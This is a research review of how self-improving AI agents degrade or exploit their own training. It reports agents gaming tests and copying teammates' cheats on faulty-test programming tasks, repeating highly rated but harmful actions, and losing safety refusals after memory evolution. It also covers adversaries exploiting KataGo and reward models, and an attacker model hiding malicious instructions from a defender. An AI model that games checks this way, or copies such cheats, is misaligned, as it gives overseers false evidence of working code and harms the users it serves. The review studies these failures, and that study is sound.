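In their experiment on memory, they had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of software repairs and summarise its experience as written strategies. Before this, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in view and the model's weights unchanged, it refused 54.4 per cent. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, so about a quarter of requests ended in neither a refusal nor working harmful code.

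A second memory experiment is closer to reward hacking. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request for which the best-rated action was wrong. In one medical case, reassurance and deep breathing had earned high ratings with earlier patients, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended deep breathing for a new patient who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated highly rated actions against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60 per cent of cases. Without the history, none of the seven models tested chose these actions.

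The researchers wrote the misleading histories themselves, so this experiment measures how agents respond to a bad record but not how often they build one, which a smaller simulation addresses. In that simulation, an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of customer service. Its behaviour stayed stable until about round 60, when it abruptly became unsafe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings.

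The decline was more gradual when agents retrained their own weights. Shao and colleagues tested models that had learned from coding problems they set themselves. Every model became less safe, although the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent trained to operate a computer no longer tended to avoid phishing sites.

The damage from workflow changes is easier to explain. A system using Qwen2.5-72B spent 20 iterations improving its procedure for writing code, and settled on drafting three answers and then combining them or choosing one. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The selection step tended to pick the most detailed draft, which is usually the most harmful one when the request is for malware, and nobody would have spotted this problem by reading the workflow.

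For tools, the researchers gave agents a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then a similar one with a hidden danger, such as an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of the second tasks, either because the tool they had made was insecure or because they used it without the necessary checks. There was no comparison with agents that wrote a fresh tool each time, so it is unclear how much of this comes from reuse. (Agents also accepted nearly all of the booby-trapped tools that the researchers offered them from outside, but that is an ordinary attack.)

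Simple remedies helped somewhat. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules brought its refusal rate back up to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4 per cent.

### What later studies added

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories drawn entirely from harmless tasks. All seven then complied with more harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. On one benchmark for web agents, compliance rose from 37 to 51 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 22 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Longer instructions can distract a language model, so the researchers also replaced the memories with the same amount of extra instruction. The rates were then 38 and 17 per cent, almost the same as the original rates, so the content of the memories was responsible for the increase.

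They attribute this to the agents' memories of completed tasks, from which they learn how to proceed but never when to stop. Storing refusals as well made the agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests. Part of the decline in safety came from greater ability rather than less caution. In some cases the memory only corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a harmful task that it had previously attempted but failed to complete. Such cases made up 39 per cent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's new failures in a household simulation, but a much smaller share on the web benchmark.

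*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-evolving agents with otherwise identical agents that could not change, using Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. All the agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar and finances. One self-evolving agent wrote itself a tool that removed private details only on request, although removing them by default would have been safer.

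The evolving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and otherwise identical agents that did not evolve failed none. The zero is a result of how the tests were chosen, because the researchers had searched for tasks that would separate the two groups. A fairer comparison includes every version of the tasks they tried during that search. On those, the evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and the others failed 833 (24 per cent). Even this is not a sample of ordinary use, but it suggests that self-evolution raised an already high failure rate by roughly a third.

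Retraining has similar effects in newer models. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families refused 96 to 99 per cent of harmful requests at first, and about 70 to 75 per cent after 500 steps of self-evolution. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

### Training on one's own output

Retraining can degrade a model even without a misleading reward. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied models in which each generation learns from the previous one's output. Rare events disappeared from the models' output, and its range narrowed. Researchers call this model collapse.

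Sampling alone can make rare events disappear when models are trained on the output of earlier models. Suppose a hard frost occurs on one winter night in 100. Engineers train a weather model on records of 100 nights, use it to generate 100 artificial nights, train a second model on those, and so on. Assume that each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. The chance that the first 100 nights contain no frost is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. The chance that frost has vanished rises to 53 per cent by the second set of nights and about 73 per cent by the fifth. Once a set contains no frost, the next model gives frost a probability of zero, so frost cannot reappear in later sets. A heating controller trained on these frost-free records would not learn to keep the pipes from freezing.

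*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists two errors that real models add to the sampling error in this example. A model may be unable to represent the true pattern however much data it has, and training may fail to find the best version of the model. All three errors accumulate over the generations.

Collapse of this kind does not meet the test for self-exploitation, because it involves no search that finds a flaw and does not require a score to rise. But the system's own method still damages its function, and the damage may not show in the average quality of its output for a while, because performance on common cases degrades last.

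The main reply to Shumailov and colleagues is that their result depends on throwing the real data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurs when synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. Xie and Hu's formula for the training data shows why mixing helps:

Dₜ = (1 − λₜ)D₀ + λₜpₜ,

where D₀ is the real data, pₜ is the output of the current model, and λₜ is the synthetic share at round t. If half of the data are always real, the probability of frost in each new set of nights can never drop below 0.5 per cent. Frost may be missing from one set, but it can return in the next.

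The amount of real data needed to prevent collapse depends partly on how collapse is defined. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) presents a proof that collapse is inevitable for bell-curve data under full replacement, and argues that keeping even 1 per cent real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. These findings are compatible, because a model that has stopped improving is not necessarily getting worse with each generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* examines errors that grow without limit, which are more alarming than a lack of improvement but easier to prevent.

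Accumulation also has a drawback. If the engineers keep their original 100 nights, including one frost, and add nine equally large artificial sets without any, frost still appears in the records but at a tenth of its true frequency. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) argues more generally that a model trained on accumulated real and artificial data can perform worse than one trained on the real data alone.

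By 2026 researchers mostly treated collapse as dependent on training conditions. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data retained, and how the amount of training data changes over time. Some newer methods try to make synthetic data useful by checking it. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), each round adds questions aimed at the current model's weaknesses, and a strong labeller supplies verified answers. Each new model is trained from the same base instead of from its predecessor, so errors in one generation's weights do not pass directly to the next. The method relies on the labeller being right, and the model being trained does not control the labeller.

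### Gains, and how little they have been tested against losses

Engineers build these loops because they improve performance. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, from 20 to 50 per cent in 80 iterations. The improvement held when the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. The final AIDE² agent matched or beat the human-designed agent it was compared with on four benchmarks that the system had not used for selection, one of them in weather forecasting. Gains that carry over to other models or benchmarks are hard to explain as exploitation of a particular score.

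These experiments are slow, so few have been done. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. Node 114 comes from a single run scored on three tasks, which shows that such a hack can happen but not how often. Srikanth and colleagues completed three full runs of AIDE² but measured the fall in reward hacking in only one of them. When they tested whether an evolved agent was also better at improving other agents, three runs on each side were too few to tell.

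Except in the refund and gunshot cases, which concern the agent's main task, the misevolution studies use safety scores as a proxy for the agent's intended function, just as the capability studies use benchmark scores. A coding agent that refuses fewer harmful requests has become less safe, and its designers would certainly count this as a failure. But most of its users want working software, and the refusal rate does not measure whether they are getting it.

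Das and colleagues measured both safety and usefulness in the same agents. On the 720 selected tests, the evolving agents completed 47.2 per cent of the tasks and the unchanging ones 35.7 per cent, so the agents that failed more safety tests were also more useful. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) suggests that current safeguards make agents more reluctant to change but no better at telling good updates from bad ones. The safeguards cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, but the share of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5 per cent. The tests used to accept or reject an update agreed with its later performance only about 56 per cent of the time.

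## Experiments in which one learned agent defeats another

AI systems that learn from their own output have had their greatest successes in games. In self-play, a program learns by playing against or alongside copies of itself. It never runs out of games, its opponent improves at the same pace, and the score measures what its designers want, which is for it to win. Self-play therefore seems to leave little for a system to exploit. Researchers have tested this by training a second agent solely to defeat one trained through self-play.

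### A goalkeeper that wins by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked humanoid robots in a physics simulator. In one game, a striker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper. Another group had trained both robots by self-play, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues kept the striker's policy fixed and trained a new goalkeeper against it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020), the goalkeeper drops to the ground and wiggles its legs, and the striker dances sideways, stamps its feet and falls over.

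The new goalkeeper is an adversarial policy, an agent trained to make one particular opponent fail. Freezing the victim turns the contest into an ordinary learning problem. Let T(s, a, v) give the probabilities of what happens next when the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action v in state s. The victim's policy πᵥ no longer changes, so the adversary faces an environment with the transitions

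T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), where v is drawn from πᵥ(s).

The victim is now part of the adversary's environment, like the friction of the ground, so a standard training method can search for any behaviour that wins. The adversary needs to play against the victim but never sees its weights. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent as many as the victims had.

The penalty game exaggerates the effect, because even goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all won 30 to 50 per cent of games. A game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker gives clearer evidence. Random and motionless blockers won less than 1 per cent of games and a normal blocker won 47 per cent, but an adversarial blocker that never stood up won 86 per cent. The researchers then hid the blocker's movements from the runner by always reporting a typical starting position. This made the runner do worse against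 the normal blocker but beat the adversary in 99 per cent of games, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw rather than by getting in its way.

The attack did not always work so well. In sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than a normal opponent.

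All of this counts as an attack under the test for self-exploitation, because the adversary's optimisation, not the victim's, found the flaw. But the flaw came from the victim's own training. Self-play rewards a striker for beating the goalkeepers that self-play produces. If none of those goalkeepers lies on the ground, training never penalises the striker for falling over when one does. The striker's win rate in training is a proxy for its ability to beat any opponent, and it can be high even when the striker would lose to an unfamiliar one.

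Gleave and colleagues tried to repair the runner by training it further against the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. They then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner. The new adversary won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were not very good at their games, so their weakness might have been due to incompetence. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether a much stronger player had a similar weakness. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learns by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Search size is measured in visits, roughly the number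 of positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

The adversary played against a frozen KataGo network from June 2022 and learned only from its own moves. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which requires a copy of the program to query but not access to its weights. An untrained adversary would lose almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it started against older versions and moved on to newer ones that searched more.

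The first successful adversary exploited a technicality in the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones have no chance of surviving. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's areas and waited for KataGo to pass. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

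Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo has many chances to save its ring of stones, but it predicts a win with high confidence until long after it has lost. This "cyclic" attack won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72 per cent when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

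The adversary loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so these players cannot be ranked on a single scale of skill. Human experts have also learned the cyclic attack and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of protecting a Go program.

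KataGo's developers had already begun one defence in December 2022, starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The defended program never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the defended program, its win rate recovered from 0 to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent as much computing as the defence.

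Tseng and colleagues also found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the newer attacks to the training. By May these attacks had almost stopped working, so Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which relied on a larger ring. It won 75 per cent of games against the May version at 4,096 visits, and still won 56 per cent when KataGo's search was increased to 65,536 visits.

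For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo partly against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final program usually beat every adversary it had trained against. But a new adversary that had played no part in the nine rounds won 81 per cent of games against it, using less than 5 per cent as much computing as the victim. The new adversary had also learned a cyclic attack.

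That figure is for 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, the same adversary won only 4 per cent of games, so the arms race had given KataGo some protection. But the adversary from the last of the nine rounds, which had trained for longer, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The version from before the arms race beat the final version in 66 per cent of games.

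The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule might fail for a large ring. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play to roughly the level of the best human players, but an adversary still beat it in 78 per cent of games.

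The adversary in this last attack had used more than four times as much computing as its victim, including its earlier training against KataGo. The result is therefore better evidence of where the flaw comes from than of how easily an attacker can find it. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against this one at 512 visits.

### Is self-play to blame?

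The cyclic attack also works on several other superhuman Go programs, which suggests a common cause. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the convolutional network and consider self-play a likely candidate. In self-play, a program meets only opponents with its own strength and habits, so it gains little from exploring unusual strategies. If both copies misjudge rings, neither will build one to exploit the other's mistake, and the error can persist through millions of games.

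Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play converge on a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. In a game like Go, a player at such an equilibrium cannot be exploited. Real training may stop at a local equilibrium instead, where small changes bring no gain but a very different strategy would win. The adversaries' success proves that KataGo had not reached a Nash equilibrium, though it does not prove that self-play was the reason.

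The case for blaming self-play rests on ruling out other causes, and Tseng and colleagues leave open that the cause might be deep learning in general. A later study gives some support to that possibility. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. They tested both on 24 published games played by the cyclic adversary. The attack's estimated chance of success was 70 per cent against a convolutional network and 24 per cent against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers.

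Self-play therefore can't be the only cause, and the architecture seems to matter too. The mixed network is a promising defence, but recorded games are an easier test than an adversary trained against it. Adversaries trained against the earlier defences were able to break them.

Both kinds of training may leave the same weakness because neither human games nor self-play games contain enough large rings to learn from. But this cannot be the only reason, because KataGo's later training included many rings and the program still failed when an adversary arranged the stones inside them slightly differently, a change that causes no difficulty for amateurs who understand the idea.

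Systems outside games are also repaired and then attacked again. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a program that had learned from a fixed set of examples to identify errors in quantum computers. Retraining the program against the attack cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent. A new attacker, trained from scratch against the retrained program, then found another weak spot.

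Some forms of self-play make systems more robust. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained against a population of opponents were mostly harder to exploit than an agent trained alone, although a specially trained opponent eventually beat all of them more than half the time. In *GPT-Red* (2026), one language model learned to hide malicious instructions in material that a second model read, while the second learned to resist them. The defender's resistance rose fairly steadily, including on tests outside its training. When only the attacker learned, it became good mainly at beating the one defender it faced. These results suggest that the main problem is a lack of variety among opponents, which self-play can but need not cause.

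### Partners that sabotage their own team

A lack of variety does more damage when agents have to cooperate. A Go program gains by finding its copy's weaknesses, but players in a cooperative game share a reward, so self-play steers them away from each other's weaknesses without fixing them. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to expose these weaknesses.

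The obvious approach is to train an agent with an adversarial partner that tries to lower their shared reward. A small game, modelled on one in the paper, shows what goes wrong. The victim chooses a row of a table, the adversary chooses a column, and both receive the number where the row and column meet.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary trained to minimise the victim's reward will always play E. The victim then gets −1 whether it plays A or B, so it has nothing to learn, and the adversary gets −1 as well. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, which they define as behaviour in which an agent's training objective leads it to act against its own incentive in the underlying game.

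The proposed solution is a rationality constraint, which limits the adversary to policies that would be the best response to at least one policy its partner might follow. C is the best response to A, and D to B. E is never the best response, because C and D always yield a reward of at least 0, so the constraint rules out E.

The adversary can still hurt the victim by answering A with D and B with C, but the victim can now limit the damage by randomizing. If the victim plays A with probability p, it earns p on average when the adversary plays C and 1 − p when the adversary plays D. The adversary will choose whichever is smaller, so the victim does best with p = ½, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against any rational adversary.

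In larger games nobody can list the best responses, so Lauffer and colleagues enforce the constraint indirectly. They train the adversary only to do well with a third agent, the manipulator, which plays so that the habits the adversary learns will clash with the victim's. They discard the manipulator afterwards. They have no proof that this always produces a rational adversary, but it worked in their experiments.

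One of these experiments used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In a cramped kitchen, a team trained by self-play scored 240. The method found a partner with which one of these cooks scored only 4.6. The cook had learned to expect that the two would move around each other clockwise, but the new partner moved anticlockwise, so they blocked each other. The partner would have done well with a cook that also moved anticlockwise.

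Such a failure can also happen without an adversary. In another simulated kitchen, two groups of cooking agents trained by self-play with slightly different settings could not work together at all. Connected devices from different manufacturers could have the same problem.

### When the adversary games its own training

Self-sabotage can also defeat the purpose of the training method that produces it. Some earlier researchers wanted agents with different strategies, so they rewarded each agent for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with the others. In the cramped kitchen, the agents scored 240 with their copies and 1.25 with one another, so they appeared to have learned incompatible ways of cooking.

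An agent paired with a different one stood in front of the plate dispenser, so that nobody could finish a dish. When Lauffer and colleagues added the rationality constraint, the agents scored 240 with one another too. The kitchen allowed few genuinely different strategies. This case meets the test for self-exploitation because the agents' own optimisation exploited a flaw in the measure of diversity, raising the measured diversity without producing the different strategies the training was meant to produce.

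Tseng and colleagues had a similar problem with one of their Go adversaries. It learned to drag out its training games until they reached a limit of 900 moves, when the software scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that the adversary could collect wins in positions that it would lose if play continued. They began to count every such game as a loss, which cut the share of games that hit the limit from 59 to 22 per cent. The share fell to zero once the penalty for hitting the limit was larger than the penalty for the heaviest possible ordinary defeat.

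### When actions disappear

A trained agent may also encounter an environment where it can no longer do what it has learned. In an earlier example, denying a heating controller access to a fan heater removed a way to cheat. Taking away an action can also do harm, depending on the action.

In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) pitted a learned adversary against an agent in small poker games. The adversary observed the agent's situation and removed legal moves before the agent chose, always leaving at least one. The agent normally lost about 0.1 per hand. In a game with around 50 possible situations, it lost 1.17 per hand when moves were removed at random and 2.57 when the adversary chose them. In a game with 5,531 situations, it lost 0.63 and 3.00, or 4.8 times as much against the adversary as with random removal.

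In a chase on a small grid, removing the move "up" everywhere had almost no effect because the agent found another way round, but removing whichever move mattered most at each point lowered the average score from 0.70 to −0.58. Training the poker agents for longer under the adversary's restrictions did not restore their performance.

Kujur mentions broken hardware and discontinued software services as natural causes of missing actions. These failures are rarely aimed at an agent's most important decisions, so the results for random removal are probably a better guide to their effects. The adversary in these experiments is also more powerful than a rival player, since it controls which moves are legal. Kujur reports that self-play makes the damage worse, but the evidence is weak. The agent lost 0.98 per hand in self-play and 0.84 against a fixed opponent, with overlapping margins of error.

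### When a model's victim is its own judge

The adversaries in these attacks were trained deliberately. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that ordinary training can also produce an adversary by accident.

Many methods for training a main model rely on a helper model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, the helper is a reward model, which learns from people's ratings and then scores the main model's answers. The essay's view is that all current learned systems solving non-trivial tasks have exploitable flaws, which would include the helper. Training moves the main model towards whatever the helper scores highly, and an answer that exploits a flaw can score very highly. The main model is therefore in the position of the adversary, with the helper as its victim.

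Training a main model against a frozen reward model is nearly the same arrangement as the penalty game, where one network was also frozen while the other learned. The main model can exploit the reward model's flaws without intending to deceive anyone, because the training algorithm searches for them. The conclusion about self-exploitation is also different here, because optimising the main model can expose flaws in the reward model meant to guide it, whereas KataGo's flaws were exposed by an outsider's optimisation.

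The essay rates the danger by how able the main model is to exploit the helper and how much it would gain by doing so. It rates the risk as high for reward models and lower for imitation learning, in which a model copies human examples and gains nothing by fooling a judge. The risk is also lower for tools that inspect a model without training it. These ratings are explicitly subjective, as are the essay's odds on when, if ever, researchers will make AI systems robust enough to rule out catastrophic exploitation: 20 per cent before AI transforms society, 45 per cent afterwards and 35 per cent never.

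Experiments with reward models support the mechanism. Over-optimisation occurs when further training against a reward model raises the score that model gives but lowers real quality, as in the Atari games that Leike and colleagues reported. The language model that learned to satisfy its judge with "Thought process:" matches the essay's prediction even more closely.

Attempts to repair judges have had much the same result as attempts to repair Go programs. Retraining protected a judge against known phrases, but the automatic search in *AdvJudge-Zero* showed that many others remain to be found.

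The evidence gives less support to the idea that a model will exploit its judge whenever it can. The Go adversaries trained without restraint because their designers wanted them to find flaws. Designers of language models want to prevent such exploitation, and they can stop optimising at the hacking threshold, as Khalaf and colleagues did; penalise unfamiliar behaviour, as Laidlaw and colleagues did; or collect new human ratings of the model's latest answers.

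FAR.AI acknowledges in its essay that new ratings help, but warns that a model may find flaws faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool the people as well. How quickly it finds flaws probably depends on the judge, since some judges are much harder to fool than others. In *GPT-Red*, training an attacker and a defender together improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks, which is another reason for hope. But the defenders were resisting malicious instructions, not grading answers, so the same method may not protect a reward model.

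### From games to open settings

These experiments are strong evidence that a system's average performance, however high, does not rule out simple and disastrous failures. KataGo is far better at Go than any human, yet Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could have avoided its fatal mistakes virtually every time. KataGo made these mistakes in a game where robustness should have been easy to achieve, since its opponent can only place a stone or pass and it trained from the start to beat an opponent.

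These experiments are poor evidence about how often such failures happen. The adversary that won 97 per cent of its games had trained for thousands of processor-days to beat one frozen program, and had a copy to practise on. An attacker outside a game may have no copy, and the operator may change the system or block the attacker after a few attempts. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this kind, in which the victim keeps learning while the adversary does. But anyone who can buy a product or download a model can practise on it in private for as long as they like.

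Most systems also have no opponent. A heating controller can have a flaw as bad as KataGo's for years without harm if nothing searches for it. But if its reward comes from a learned model of comfort, its own training may do the searching.

Open settings are harder to defend in other ways. Gleave and colleagues found that their attack worked much better between humanoid robots than between four-legged ones, which have fewer joints for the victim to observe. This comparison of only two robot bodies suggests that an adversary gains from having more to vary, and a home or an office offers far more to vary than either. The rules of a game also settle who won, so KataGo's defeat was clear, but a model that fools its own reward model may look successful until somebody measures its work in another way.

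## Experiments on cheating that spreads between agents

Researchers trained the adversaries in the Go and penalty experiments to make another agent fail. Most agents that share a network have no such opponent. They work for the same people, read each other's code and build on it. If one finds a flaw in the scoring, the others can see how. An agent that follows the rules when it works alone might then break them in a team, without any change to its weights.

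An agent that copies a cheat does not meet the test for self-exploitation, because another agent found the flaw. The team does meet it if one member finds the flaw and the rest copy it, because the team's own search has then raised its score while its work got worse. A team can therefore be a threat to itself even if nearly all its members would be harmless alone.

### One faulty test and a shared file

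In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) looked for this effect in 17 experiments and fixed each one's design, sample size and predictions in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, although an agent that worked for three rounds counts three times. About four fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

The tasks were programming problems from ImpossibleBench, each with one faulty test that no correct program can pass. The instructions told agents not to change the tests or treat tested inputs as special cases, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed or report the fault, while a cheating agent broke the rules to pass.

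When Luna agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a file of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected depending on whether it had passed the visible tests. In the first round the file was empty, so agents had nothing to copy, but 33 per cent still cheated.

This effect came from a sentence in the team instructions, not from being in a team. The sentence stated that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Single agents that received it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that did not receive it cheated in 4 of 68. Team size made no visible difference either. With an empty file, 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated. In Ozer and Nti's experiments, adding one sentence to the instructions had the opposite effect and stopped all cheating on their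 tasks.

In later rounds, when the file had entries, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because teammates work on the same problem, and if one copy of a model cheats on a problem, other copies are more likely to cheat on it too.

Vaid's planted files avoid this difficulty, because agents working on the same problems saw different entries. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Luna's high starting rate is presumably due to the sentence about acceptance. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tried and in two small open models. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated. With an accepted cheat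 in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, though 84 cases are too few to rule out a true cheating rate of up to about 4 per cent.

The tendency also carried over to new problems, but mostly within the same conversation. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty file in the conversation where they had worked on the earlier one. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the earlier problem, 70 per cent cheated on the new one, against 32 per cent of those whose earlier file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

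### Permission or method

An accepted cheat could spread because other agents may take its label as a sign that the team tolerates cheating, or because they may learn from its code how to pass when every honest program fails. The table combines Luna's results from three of Vaid's experiments and shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

| | No cheat in view | A teammate's cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
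| Acceptance not mentioned | 6 | 64 |
| Acceptance mentioned | 44 | 96 |

Permission and a method each seem to be enough to lead agents to cheat, though the comparison is rough because the experiments differed in small ways. Agents that knew only that passing code is accepted often devised a cheat of their own. Agents that saw an unlabelled cheat, with no mention of acceptance, cheated even more often.

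A teammate's code shows an agent what teammates do as well as how to cheat, so the 64 per cent can't be attributed to method alone. Vaid came closer to isolating method by giving single agents a working cheat with no named author. Cheating rose only from 4 to 12 cases in 60, and attributing the code to an accepted teammate made no difference. The permission explanation predicts a further rise, so this result counts against it. The code itself may also matter, since agents in another experiment copied cheats written by real agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

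The experiments that changed only the label measure the effect of acceptance more cleanly. Luna agents copied an accepted cheat 96 per cent of the time. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68 per cent still copied it. Vaid reports that the odds of copying were 22 times as high for an accepted cheat as for one that was rejected, reversed or unlabelled. Odds make the difference sound larger than it is, since even a fall from 96 to 68 per cent cuts the odds elevenfold. The label clearly matters, but permission can hardly be the whole explanation, because two thirds of agents copied the cheat even after reading that the cheater had been penalised.

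Agents may also misunderstand the task, because a program's acceptance is some evidence that the team wants the odd answer in the test. When Vaid added a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 61 to 32 per cent for Terra, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for Luna. GPT-4.1's rate fell just slightly, from 86 to 80 per cent, when a header marked the file as being for information only.

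Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. That was half the rate after the audit and about five times the rate among agents working alone.

In some other experiments, agents have no method to learn from each other. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant under an environmental regulation, and certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the rest. Any model can pick a cheaper supplier, so news about a peer can change only what an agent takes to be normal or risky. When enforcement was low, news that a peer had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8 to 92 per cent. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance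 in two of the twelve models, by 41 and 28 percentage points, but most showed no clear response.

Agents can also follow one another when there is nothing to gain. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), researchers told each agent which of two opinions every other agent supported, then asked it to choose. Groups of agents running on a single model sometimes settled on a different opinion from the one they reached when they started evenly split. This did not happen when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels.

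### Warnings from honest agents

Honest agents can influence a team as well. In one of Vaid's experiments with an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When an honest agent posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 18 did. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no effect. In another experiment, with one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings.

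Warnings worked much less well once the cheat had been accepted, with 82 per cent of agents cheating despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the same warning concerned an unlabelled cheat. A note that an honest agent left in the file, above its own code, had even less effect. With the note, 78 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 81 without it.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, found warnings more effective against a different kind of contagion. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads an agent to pass it on to other agents. They wrote such ideas into the instructions of one agent in a team of six assigned to write software. A devotion to whale welfare spread through a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which started a whale conservation project. Harmful ideas, such as that AI is superior to people, spread less well. A brief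 warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. *Mind Viruses* describes the risk as real but currently limited.

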